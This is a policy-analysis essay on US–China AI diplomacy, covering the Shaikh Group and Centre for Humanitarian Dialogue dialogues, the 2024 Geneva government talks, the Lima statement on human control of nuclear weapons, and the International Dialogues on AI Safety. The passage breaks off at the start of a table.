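Secrecy no longer protected the participants once news of the meetings leaked. Cohen's article, written for the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, presented the meetings as covert dealings with "CCP-backed" Tsinghua, and noted that the companies, the university, the White House and the Shaikh Group had not immediately replied to questions. Firstpost reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua all declined to comment. An announced meeting on the same subjects would probably have made a less interesting story. By staying silent after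 the leak, the participants gave readers little to counter the suspicion that they had something to hide.

Other dialogues keep their discussions confidential but disclose that they took place. Tsinghua CISS announced the November 2025 round in Dubai on its website less than three weeks after it ended and named the two delegation leaders. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published a list of delegates and the agreed text after its off-the-record digital economy dialogue that October.

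The Shaikh Group could have followed either example and still kept its discussions confidential. Without a list of participants, outsiders cannot tell whether the right people were there. Neither Il Sole 24 Ore nor Firstpost says who paid for the meetings, a question both governments would ask.

### The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and military AI

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), the Geneva mediator that later worked with CISS on the China–Europe talks, left a slightly fuller written record. HD has worked in China since 2008 and has more than 300 staff. It says it has mediated in over 80% of the world's violent conflicts, but this is hard for outsiders to check because the organisation works discreetly.

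For two years the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) consulted Chinese, American and other experts, in person and online, about limits on weapons that rely heavily on AI. HD's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* describes the participants as academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence, weapons-design and legal backgrounds. They included an international delegation from Europe and Latin America. Some participants had attended the UN's expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, where delegates tend to repeat national positions. HD wanted to see whether people could find common ground away from those positions before such weapons became too widespread to limit.

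Mediators had a good reason to use former officers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that China's military did not want to talk about AI with its American counterpart. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, had written about the need for dialogue in 2020, and an American national commission had recommended such talks in 2021. A mediator could at least reach former officers, who knew how the military thought even if they no longer spoke for it.

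The consultation produced a draft code of conduct, but HD claims very little for it. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, a short release notice, "security-conscious experts" agreed that considering restrictions such as those in the draft could make the systems safer and reduce the risk of escalation. On that wording, they did not agree to adopt the restrictions, or even that these were the right ones. The notice does not list the provisions. Neither of HD's two descriptions dates the consultation or the draft, so it is hard to tell whether the code came before or after the official statements that resemble it.

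HD does not name any government that took up the draft. Washington and Beijing also declined to join a comparable public text, a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. At the summit where they declined, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, said weapons must always remain under human control, so Beijing's refusal did not mean it rejected every principle. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua that a major global convention was unlikely in the short term and called for pragmatic dialogue instead, Yang reports in the South China Morning Post.

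Official discussion is still at an early stage. The UN held its first meeting on AI in the military domain only in June 2026, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an "informal exchange". A draft code may still be useful to diplomats at this stage, but HD's experts may have been wrong to hope that a discreet process could move faster than the weapons' development.

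HD's more recent work is narrower. In its China–Europe dialogues with CISS, participants worked through cases such as a military AI system that mistakes a civilian ship for a hostile one, and asked who would be accountable if an AI-enabled weapon caused unintended harm on land. They proposed starting with technical faults and exchanges of information about incidents, then building from there. They also recommended inviting defence and foreign-policy officials as observers, so that the proposals would be more likely to reach people who could act on them.

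## The official US–China meeting in Geneva, May 2024

In May 2024, seven months after the Shaikh Group's second meeting of company staff and academics in Geneva, American and Chinese officials met in the city without a mediator for the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold such talks at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Swissinfo's *Geneva to host US-China talks on the risks of AI* reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, scheduled the meeting with the Chinese during a visit to Bangkok in January. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reports that Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi confirmed the plan in Beijing in April.

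### Why Geneva

Neither government has publicly explained why the talks were held in Geneva, and Associated Press reporters covering them couldn't find a reason either. Their story in Global News, *U.S., China hold first high-level talks on AI*, offers only two possible explanations: Geneva's reputation as a hub of diplomacy and a UN agency's AI conference there later that month.

Habit may have played a part in the choice of Switzerland. In October 2021, Sullivan had met Xi's top diplomatic aide, Yang Jiechi, in Zurich. The Star's *Why Switzerland* (2021) remarked that at least neither rival had anything against the host country. The AI talks also went through Sullivan, so a country that had already worked as a venue for him was an easy choice.

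The Swiss seem to have done little beyond providing the location. Swissinfo, part of the Swiss public broadcaster, mentions no Swiss role in arranging or running the talks. The Swiss did far more in May 2025, when American and Chinese trade negotiators met in the Swiss ambassador's private residence in Geneva. Geneva Solutions, a local news outlet, credited Swiss diplomacy with bringing them together. The 2024 meeting is therefore evidence about holding talks in a neutral country, but not about what an active neutral host could do.

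The two governments didn't need neutral ground to meet. Relations were improving in early 2024. A Chinese military delegation visited the Pentagon in January, and Blinken went to Beijing in April. The usual worry that governments choose neutral sites when relations are at their worst therefore applies less here than in most cases.

### Who came

Both governments published the offices that took part, and the lists agree.

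| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security, National Security Council; Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, State Department | Yang Tao, director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs, Foreign Ministry |
| Offices | White House, State Department, Department of Commerce | Foreign Ministry, Ministry of Science and Technology, National Development and Reform Commission, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Office |

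Four of the six Chinese bodies on the lists deal mainly with technology, industry or the economy at home, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates China's generative AI services. On the American side, the Department of Commerce contained both the new AI Safety Institute and the bureau that runs chip export controls, and the White House didn't specify which of them sent people. The lists therefore complicate the usual account of a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy officials. Outsiders can't count the engineers on either side without the names of the junior delegates.

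Still, the Americans clearly did not get the discussion they wanted. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). This account favours the American side and may come largely from it, but it is compatible with the official lists of participants. A ministry can send someone who knows its regulations but has never thought about how a model might escape human control, and the head of the Chinese delegation was a diplomat who worked daily on relations with the United States.

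MacCarthy and Schonander add that the meeting focused on military AI, which is hard to reconcile with the official record. Neither government listed its defence ministry as a participant or mentioned weapons in its published summary. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment also told Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, that he expected little substance on military uses. But American officials did plan to complain about China's use of AI in its armed forces and security services, which may explain why MacCarthy and Schonander described the meeting that way.

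### The two readouts

The governments announced different agendas before they met. The White House said the two sides would discuss how each understood and addressed the risks of advanced AI systems, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). In Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese Foreign Ministry listed three items: the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". If the two sides had agreed on this agenda, as the ministry said, the Americans had accepted a last item that left room for export controls, a subject they wanted to avoid.

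Neither side planned a joint statement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) and the Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated in full, compare as follows:

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Complaint about the other side | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
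| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development for all countries, which requires safe, secure and trustworthy systems | AI should be people-centred, beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global rules | Keep building global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the UN, and widely accepted standards |
| Common ground | None stated on substance | Both sides see opportunities and risks in AI |
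| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open, as part of managing competition | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government left the other's complaint out of its own text. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. The two English versions of the Chinese text differ in harshness. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the Chinese government's website, has "restrictions and repression" where Geopolitechs has "restrictions and pressure". The CGTN version calls the UN the "main channel" for governance.

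The disagreement over the UN was narrower than it appears in the readouts. Two months before the meeting, China and more than 120 other countries had co-sponsored an American-led General Assembly resolution on AI. Washington was willing to use the UN, but Keaten and Chan point out that a leading role for it could sideline the United States.

Chinese officials raised the containment complaint on neutral ground, included it in their readout and, if the American-leaning account is right, let it take over much of the day. Chinese state media took the same line. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) carried a subheading in which experts blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation. Sullivan later told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". The neutral location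 did not change Beijing's suspicion of limits proposed by the United States.

So the claim that neutral ground removes the suspicion fails its most direct test. It is harder to say whether neutral ground reduced the suspicion, because the same officials did not hold a comparable meeting in Washington or Beijing that spring. The nearest comparison is much later and suggests that the venue was not the deciding factor. The two governments had not kept chip controls out of the Geneva talks, but they did so when they discussed AI in Manhattan in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

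### Chips for safety

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) uses "chips for safety" to mean a deal in which Washington would ease its export controls on advanced chips and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer writes that such a deal was rejected in 2024. Public accounts of Geneva describe Chinese pressure over the controls and an American refusal before the meeting, but no formal Chinese offer.

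A senior American official told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", and also ruled out technical collaboration and joint frontier research, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Beijing would have preferred to talk about developing AI together, according to a note by the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, that Han quotes. The Americans had therefore excluded both things China most wanted before the talks began.

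The American position also had a weak point. Radio Free Asia reported that, in a briefing before the talks, a US official said China was using AI in ways that undermined American and allied security, and that Washington had "taken targeted actions to address those risks". The official did not name the actions, but they most likely included the chip controls. If so, Washington was treating the controls as a response to AI risk while refusing to negotiate over them at a meeting about AI risk. That gave Chinese diplomats a fair reason to bring them up, even if they also hoped to get them lifted.

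The United States still had good reasons to refuse the trade. Chips are hard to get back once shipped, and a promise to develop AI safely is hard to check. In 2026, Singer still described tests for extreme risks as nascent and mostly unstandardised in both countries, so in 2024 American officials would have had little means of telling whether Beijing was keeping its promise. A trade would also have made safety look like a favour to Washington, even though China has its own reasons to want it.

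### Why no second round followed

*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* noted that neither government announced a further meeting when the talks ended. In late August, Wang and Sullivan met near Beijing and agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to a Xinhua report in China Daily. Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* attributes the announcement to Beijing. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) lists AI safety and risk among the Woodside commitments that the two sides were still carrying out. More than three months after the first round, both governments still seemed to want a second, and any explanation for why it did not happen has to account for that.

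Hass called the meeting shambolic and blamed poor preparation. He told the Brookings podcast that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Han reported that officials discussed the agenda several times after Woodside, but Washington and Beijing still announced different agendas, which supports Hass. The same week, American and Chinese experts in Thailand held what DefenseScoop called a "well-planned, and deeper-diving" exchange. Poor preparation explains why the May meeting went badly, but not why diplomats hadn't held a better one by January.

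The choice of delegates has the same limits as an explanation. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to match the other's political weight and to bring technical experts from the agencies concerned. Hass wants diplomats to align agendas and expectations before the meeting. Both proposals are sensible, and the two governments could have carried them out before a second round without much difficulty if they had cared enough. MacCarthy and Schonander also recommend an exchange of information rather than a negotiation, with export controls kept separate. The Americans had planned roughly this format for Geneva, but it failed because the Chinese had not accepted it. A future organiser would therefore need to settle the format with both sides.

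Export controls are a stronger candidate, since they soured the meeting and Washington tightened them again before the end of 2024. But Beijing still agreed in August to a second round, and Xi still joined Biden's statement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November and agreed to a new dialogue in 2026. The controls therefore did not make talks impossible, though they probably made Beijing less eager for them.

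Low Chinese interest fits the months after Geneva better. Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang were sincere when they authorised the talks, but that their urgency was "considerably lower than ours" and that they expected a long process. The phrase "at an appropriate time" is what one would expect from a government in no hurry. Zhao's account of Chinese motives, as Han reports it, also supports this explanation. He thought Beijing wanted insight, influence and a reputation as a responsible power. A first meeting supplied some of each, and a quick second one would have added little. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that China was ever as uninterested in the most powerful AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. Both views could be right, because Chinese engineers may have been worried well before their leaders felt any need to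 hurry.

The American election explains the longer gap. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue and found them uninterested. He has a motive for blaming his successors, but others saw the same attitude. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was still "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

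Most likely, therefore, Beijing let 2024 pass without setting a date for a second meeting, perhaps also waiting to see who would win the US presidential election, and Washington lost interest from January 2025. Preparation and delegates explain the quality of the one meeting that took place, but they explain much less about why there was no second.

### Whether another city would have helped

Moving the talks to Singapore, Beijing or Washington would not have changed the export controls, the election or the priorities of the Chinese leadership. It might have changed the delegations slightly, because in Beijing or Washington the home side could have brought in specialists for a single session. But six Chinese bodies sent people to Geneva, so travel can't have been much of an obstacle.

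A third party could have made a difference to the agenda, though only by convening the talks, not just by hosting them in a different city. A convener who had compared the two agendas beforehand could have proposed a separate session for export controls, or at least warned both delegations what to expect. Washington would still have refused to bargain over chips. But the Chinese complaint might have taken an hour instead of displacing the discussion of AI risk, and the Americans would have had time to ask Beijing for people who could discuss that risk.

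### The case for a first exchange

The two governments did what they had said they would do at the meeting, and some of the criticism holds them to a standard they never set. American officials said beforehand that they expected no deliverables, only an exchange of views that would shape later rounds. SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* described the meeting as "an opening exchange of views". The Americans planned to explain their voluntary commitments with leading companies and their safety-testing requirements, and to hear the Chinese equivalent.

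The meeting also served purposes that didn't depend on agreement. One American official told reporters that the United States would be more credible with the rest of the world if others saw it dealing seriously with China on safety. Washington also learned something about Beijing's priorities when the Chinese side called extreme risks academic. In July 2026, former American officials made a similar case for the renewed talks, arguing that dialogue gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

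Chinese commentators were more positive about the meeting than the Americans who attended it. Peng (2024), in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, called it a good beginning. Experts quoted in China Daily by Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, said it had created a platform for the two countries to learn from each other's experience of governing AI.

This defence is reasonable for May 2024, but it gets weaker with every month that nobody used the platform. An opening exchange is most useful if the same people return with answers, and what they learn about each other's thinking goes out of date. By the time the governments prepared to talk again in 2026, Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's, according to Singer. At least some Chinese scientists were now measuring the dangers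 that the delegation in Geneva had reportedly called academic.

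## Leaders' summits from Woodside to Busan and the nuclear weapons statement

Biden and Xi's meeting in November 2023 produced the mandate for the Geneva talks, and their next meeting, in Lima, produced the only bilateral text on AI that the two governments agreed on in 2024. Both times the presidents were attending the annual APEC summit. APEC's own discussions of AI are mostly about economic development, as *AI Safety in China #23* observes of the 2025 summit. The forum is useful to American and Chinese diplomats because it usually brings both presidents to one place each autumn without either having to make a state visit to the other's country. Biden met Xi three times as president without going to China.

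The Biden administration also used these meetings to repair contacts that had broken down after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon incident. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), an official recalled that the Americans had concentrated on military communication, counternarcotics and AI in 2023. They wanted small steps that would reopen channels.

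### A promise to talk, made in California

The first commitment on AI came when Biden hosted Xi at Woodside, south of San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Biden told reporters afterwards that the two countries would bring their experts together to discuss the risks and safety of AI, and that almost every major leader he met abroad wanted to talk about AI.

A few days before the summit, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) describes experts' surprise at the word "ban", since neither country had shown any sign of accepting a binding restriction. The American ambassador to APEC said before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI. He was right, and Good Morning America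 noted that the leaders issued no joint statement at all.

Still, Xi had agreed to government talks on AI risk while visiting the United States, whose chip controls he resented. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a May 2026 Los Angeles Times article, he and Wang Yi seemed serious at Woodside about opening a channel for AI emergencies. The governments did not agree on one until September 2026, but Xi had endorsed the idea without meeting on neutral ground.

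### The wording in Lima

Biden and Xi met again on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They talked for about 90 minutes, according to Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The two governments again issued no joint document, so the agreement consists of matching passages in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

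| Subject | American text | Chinese text, in English |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and international cooperation" | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer, enhance international cooperation" |
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
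| Military AI | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" |

The nuclear wording is identical, and the other two passages differ about as much as two translations of one agreed text would. The summaries the governments published after Geneva, six months earlier, had overlapped very little. The rest of the American readout from Lima largely repeated the one from Woodside, and the Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* identifies the nuclear sentence as the only notable development.

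The "responsible" wording in Lima may well have come from the Chinese side, since China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, had already asked countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. The word still looks like a Chinese concession because, as Tong Zhao told Breaking Defense in 2023, Beijing often refused to endorse "responsible" military practices, finding the term politically charged.

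In Lima, Xi complained about containment, as Chinese officials had in Geneva. He told Biden that containing China was "unwise, unacceptable and bound to fail", and that Washington should not use national security as a pretext for holding other countries back. He also attacked "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Biden defended the controls. The two presidents still affirmed the AI text, whereas similar complaints had reportedly dominated the Geneva meeting. Both meetings took place in third countries, so a neutral location cannot explain the difference.

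### How Beijing came to agree

The Americans had wanted this sentence for some time. In February 2023 they included a similar promise in a draft declaration on military AI that they hoped other countries would endorse. In June, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, Sullivan said in a speech that Washington would seek a global accord barring AI from authorising a nuclear strike without a human in the decision loop. But by November the State Department had removed the nuclear promise from its declaration. Bonnie Jenkins, its ambassador for arms control, said many countries welcomed the promise, but the subject needed much more discussion and she did not want it to put off potential signatories.

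China was reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons at all. *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide* reports that nuclear arms talks stalled after months of American pressure and a brief official exchange. In September 2024 Beijing also declined to endorse a Seoul conference's text on military AI, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed since then, he replied that he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

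China turned down a principle in Seoul and accepted nearly the same one in Lima two months later. An American ally had organised the Seoul conference, while Chinese officials had an equal say in the wording at Lima. This fits Cai Cuihong's objection to frameworks that others have defined. However, the Seoul text also covered many other military uses of AI, so China would have been accepting much more. Beijing may also have preferred to give the nuclear promise directly to Washington, which wanted it most. The comparison suggests that who writes the text matters, but it cannot separate that from these other explanations.

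No public account identifies who drafted the Lima sentence or where they drafted it. When a reporter suggested that officials must have negotiated it beforehand, Sullivan answered only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

The most likely route to the agreement was the channel between Sullivan and Wang, which an American official described before the summit as a place for "difficult, low-profile conversations". In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), given in Beijing that August, Sullivan counted four earlier meetings with Wang since May 2023, which took place in Vienna, Malta, Washington and Bangkok. Officials had been preparing for Lima since the August visit. Third countries therefore played a part as places where the two men got used to dealing with each other, though their last known meeting before the agreement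 was in China.

The Geneva talks may have helped keep AI under discussion, but they probably contributed little to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counts them as a step towards Lima, and both governments described the Lima text as building on their AI dialogue. But the published lists and readouts from Geneva give no sign that nuclear weapons were discussed there. The White House official also said that the two sides' conversations on AI had paved the way for China to co-sponsor an American resolution at the UN in March 2024. That was two months before Geneva, so officials were already discussing AI elsewhere.

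### What the sentence leaves out

The sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima covers only the decision to use them. The Los Angeles Times summarised the agreement much more broadly, as one to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors that detect an attack, the software that interprets their data, and the communications that carry orders. The term "AI" doesn't appear in the agreed sentence, although the sentences around it are about AI.

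The American draft of February 2023 contained a broader promise, which Britain and France had also made. It required human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president, with a few minutes to respond, orders a strike. This would satisfy the Lima sentence, because a human made the decision. The older promise would also require human control and involvement in producing the information behind that decision.

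Neither government has published a definition of human control to go with the statement. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to define autonomous weapons very narrowly, counting only those that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off. This lets China say it supports a ban while exempting most of the systems a military might want to build. A similarly narrow reading of "human control" could require only that one officer approve whatever a machine recommends.

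The presidents did not provide for verification either. Proper verification would require each side to let the other's engineers examine the software in its launch system. Neither military is likely to allow that, so each government has to take the other's word. The statement's wording is also fairly weak, since the presidents "affirmed the need" for human control but did not promise to maintain it. One reason for the caution is that, under American law, a president arguably cannot accept a binding restriction on weapons without Congress.

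The statement covers conventional weapons, cyber operations and military planning only in its line about prudence, and it does not address the size of the two nuclear arsenals. Sullivan told reporters that arms control concerns how many weapons countries have and where they deploy them, whereas this was a step in reducing the risk of mistakes. China still refused to discuss numbers in May 2026, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026).

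*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but still have not formally committed to renouncing one. Perry World House expects the danger to depend more on how armed forces build AI into their training, doctrine and routines. The Lima statement has almost no bearing on these.

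Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried instead that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. Washington didn't have to change its own policy, since, as Nover notes, an American memo of October 2024 had already barred AI from bypassing launch protocols. Beijing, however, had never made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

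### Peru, the deadline and the presidents

Peru has the weakest claim to credit. Sullivan said Biden went to Xi's hotel because the two presidents took turns hosting, "my turn, your turn". Biden had hosted at Woodside, so Xi was the formal host in Lima and the Chinese chose the hotel. The Chinese had also chosen the hotel in Bali in 2022, when the presidents met alongside a G20 summit. Neither the US nor the Chinese account of the Lima meeting mentions any Peruvian help.

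Peru was not an especially neutral setting either. Xi was opening a large Chinese port there that week, and a reporter asked American officials whether the United States was losing ground in Latin America. Nobody on the American side seems to have objected to the venue. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that Xi had met Biden "upon request", a phrase Chinese diplomats often use, which suggested that the Americans were keener to meet. The venue therefore did not hide which side had asked for the meeting, which is one possible purpose of meeting in a neutral country.

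The fixed date is a better explanation. Officials had known since August that the presidents would probably meet at APEC or the G20, and after Trump won the election on 5 November, any text they wanted from Biden and Xi had to be ready within days. Xi also had his own reason to want something settled, because he was trying to set baselines for the relationship before Trump took office, according to The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024). A later case also supports the idea that an approaching summit speeds officials up. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials announced plans for the incident channel in September 2026, before Trump and Xi met in Washington.

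A deadline cannot create agreement when one side isn't ready, though. Woodside and the Seoul conference also had deadlines, and the press had reported before Woodside that a nuclear pledge was coming.

The nuclear weapons statement probably required the presidents' own authority. The American president has sole authority to order the use of the country's nuclear weapons, and Xi chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces. Yang Tao, the diplomat who led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, could hardly have made a promise about a decision that belonged to Xi. The presidents' control over these weapons also made the promise easy to give, because few leaders want to hand that power to a machine. Joe Wang, a former State Department official, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree. Presidential authority might achieve less on chips or model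 testing, where a promise would require both countries to give something up.

### Busan, October 2025

Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025 at an air base in Busan, South Korea, again alongside an APEC summit. Xi mentioned cooperation on AI, but the American side did not publicly acknowledge the remark. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that the presidents did not discuss AI in depth and that no further talks on it had followed by May 2026.

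Preparation was the most obvious thing missing from the Busan meeting, which had a fixed date and two leaders with full authority. Before Lima, CNAS writes, there had been "a year of grinding diplomacy" on the nuclear weapons statement. By the Busan meeting, nobody in Washington had taken over Sullivan's work on AI with the Chinese. The change of host is unlikely to explain the silence on AI. South Korea is an American ally and Peru is not, but the presidents still agreed on a trade truce in Busan.

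A month before Busan, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. That position did not rule out a deal between two governments, but it shows how little interest the US government had in AI diplomacy.

It is also unclear what Xi was offering. At the same APEC summit, he promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization that would deal with development strategies as well as rules and technical standards. He may have been thinking of trade and investment when he spoke to Trump, rather than the dangers of advanced models. Concordia AI is more hopeful and reads the remark as a possible sign that Beijing wanted to resume the dialogue last held in Geneva. On that reading, Beijing was now keener to talk than Washington, the reverse of 2023.

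### Symbolism and follow-up

The Diplomat wrote at the time of the Lima statement that initiatives launched under a lame-duck president "have little value". Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that Trump's team would act on the agreement, and for a year and a half it did not.

The summit format makes follow-up harder. In Lima, Biden and Xi had to fit AI in among Ukraine, North Korean troops, Taiwan, the South China Sea, Haiti, trade and Americans detained in China. They had time to approve a sentence but not to work out what it meant. The next chance usually comes a year later, possibly with a different president.

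Defenders of these meetings reply that even a brief statement by the presidents gives officials permission to do the detailed work. Woodside supports this view, since a brief promise there led to the Geneva talks within six months. Such permission probably matters more in China, where a diplomat who discusses nuclear weapons with Americans needs to know that the leadership approves. The promise at Woodside did not make the Geneva talks useful, but without it there would probably have been no talks.

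Lima is a harder case for the defenders, because officials had permission and did not use it. Sullivan, who helped negotiate the agreement and could be expected to defend it, told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that it had been "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could do something together on AI. Others have also treated it as a model. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, people in the AI industry were advising his administration to seek narrow deals on specific risks, like the one on nuclear weapons, rather than a single sweeping agreement. Chatham House suggested that the presidents could compare their fears about AI and nuclear escalation even though China would not discuss its arsenal. Perry World House now has a project looking for further agreements of this kind.

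In November 2026, after Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding extends the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons, under an American president who had shown no interest in that principle when he took office. It also shares Lima's main weakness, since neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

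## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their joint Chinese and Western conveners

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a Track II series and the main example of co-convening on AI, with senior Chinese and Western scientists jointly inviting the participants. The scientists who attend spend two to four days on AI alone, far longer than the presidents had for it in Lima, and write detailed demands that no government has to accept. The series has met in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, in April 2026, England again. The same few people have led it throughout, so it allows a fairer comparison of Chinese and European venues than most dialogues do.

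### Who invites and who does the work

Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. All four signed the latest statement in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

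The two sides share the staff work less evenly. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, worked with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation to organise the first meeting, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which is now the secretariat. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* describes the forum as a project inside FAR.AI that became independent in the second half of 2024. The forum takes no money from AI companies, but its funding is Western, which raises other questions.

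Heide also co-wrote the 2023 advice to organisers that lists neutrality among the criteria for a site, yet he has since taken the series to China twice, each time with a Chinese institution as the local partner. Brookings and CISS each have their own staff for their dialogue. At IDAIS, a Western nonprofit does most of the preparation, and Yao, Zhang and any local partner hold the Chinese share of the ownership. The organisers do consult in China before meeting elsewhere. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua. Public accounts don't explain how the four conveners choose guests, or whether one can veto another's choice.

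The participants write a consensus statement at every meeting, usually before any officials arrive. In Beijing they finished it on the first day and presented it to officials and company heads on the second. In Venice they drafted it during the first half of the event and then showed it to policy experts, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Because of this order, the scientists don't have to bargain with governments over wording, but no official has a stake in the statement.

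Governance experts, company staff and the organisers sign the statements along with the scientists. Four employees of the Safe AI Forum signed in Venice, so the signatory totals slightly overstate how many leading researchers agreed. The statements are also more political than *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of Singapore's scientific exchange and sets out what researchers should study.

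### Five meetings, five statements

The counts below cover people at mainland Chinese institutions and come from the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Venice list omits Ya-Qin Zhang, who attended, so the correct count for Venice is probably 12 of 32.

| Date and place | Partners | Chinese signatories | Officials reported | Main demands |
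|---|---|---|---|---|
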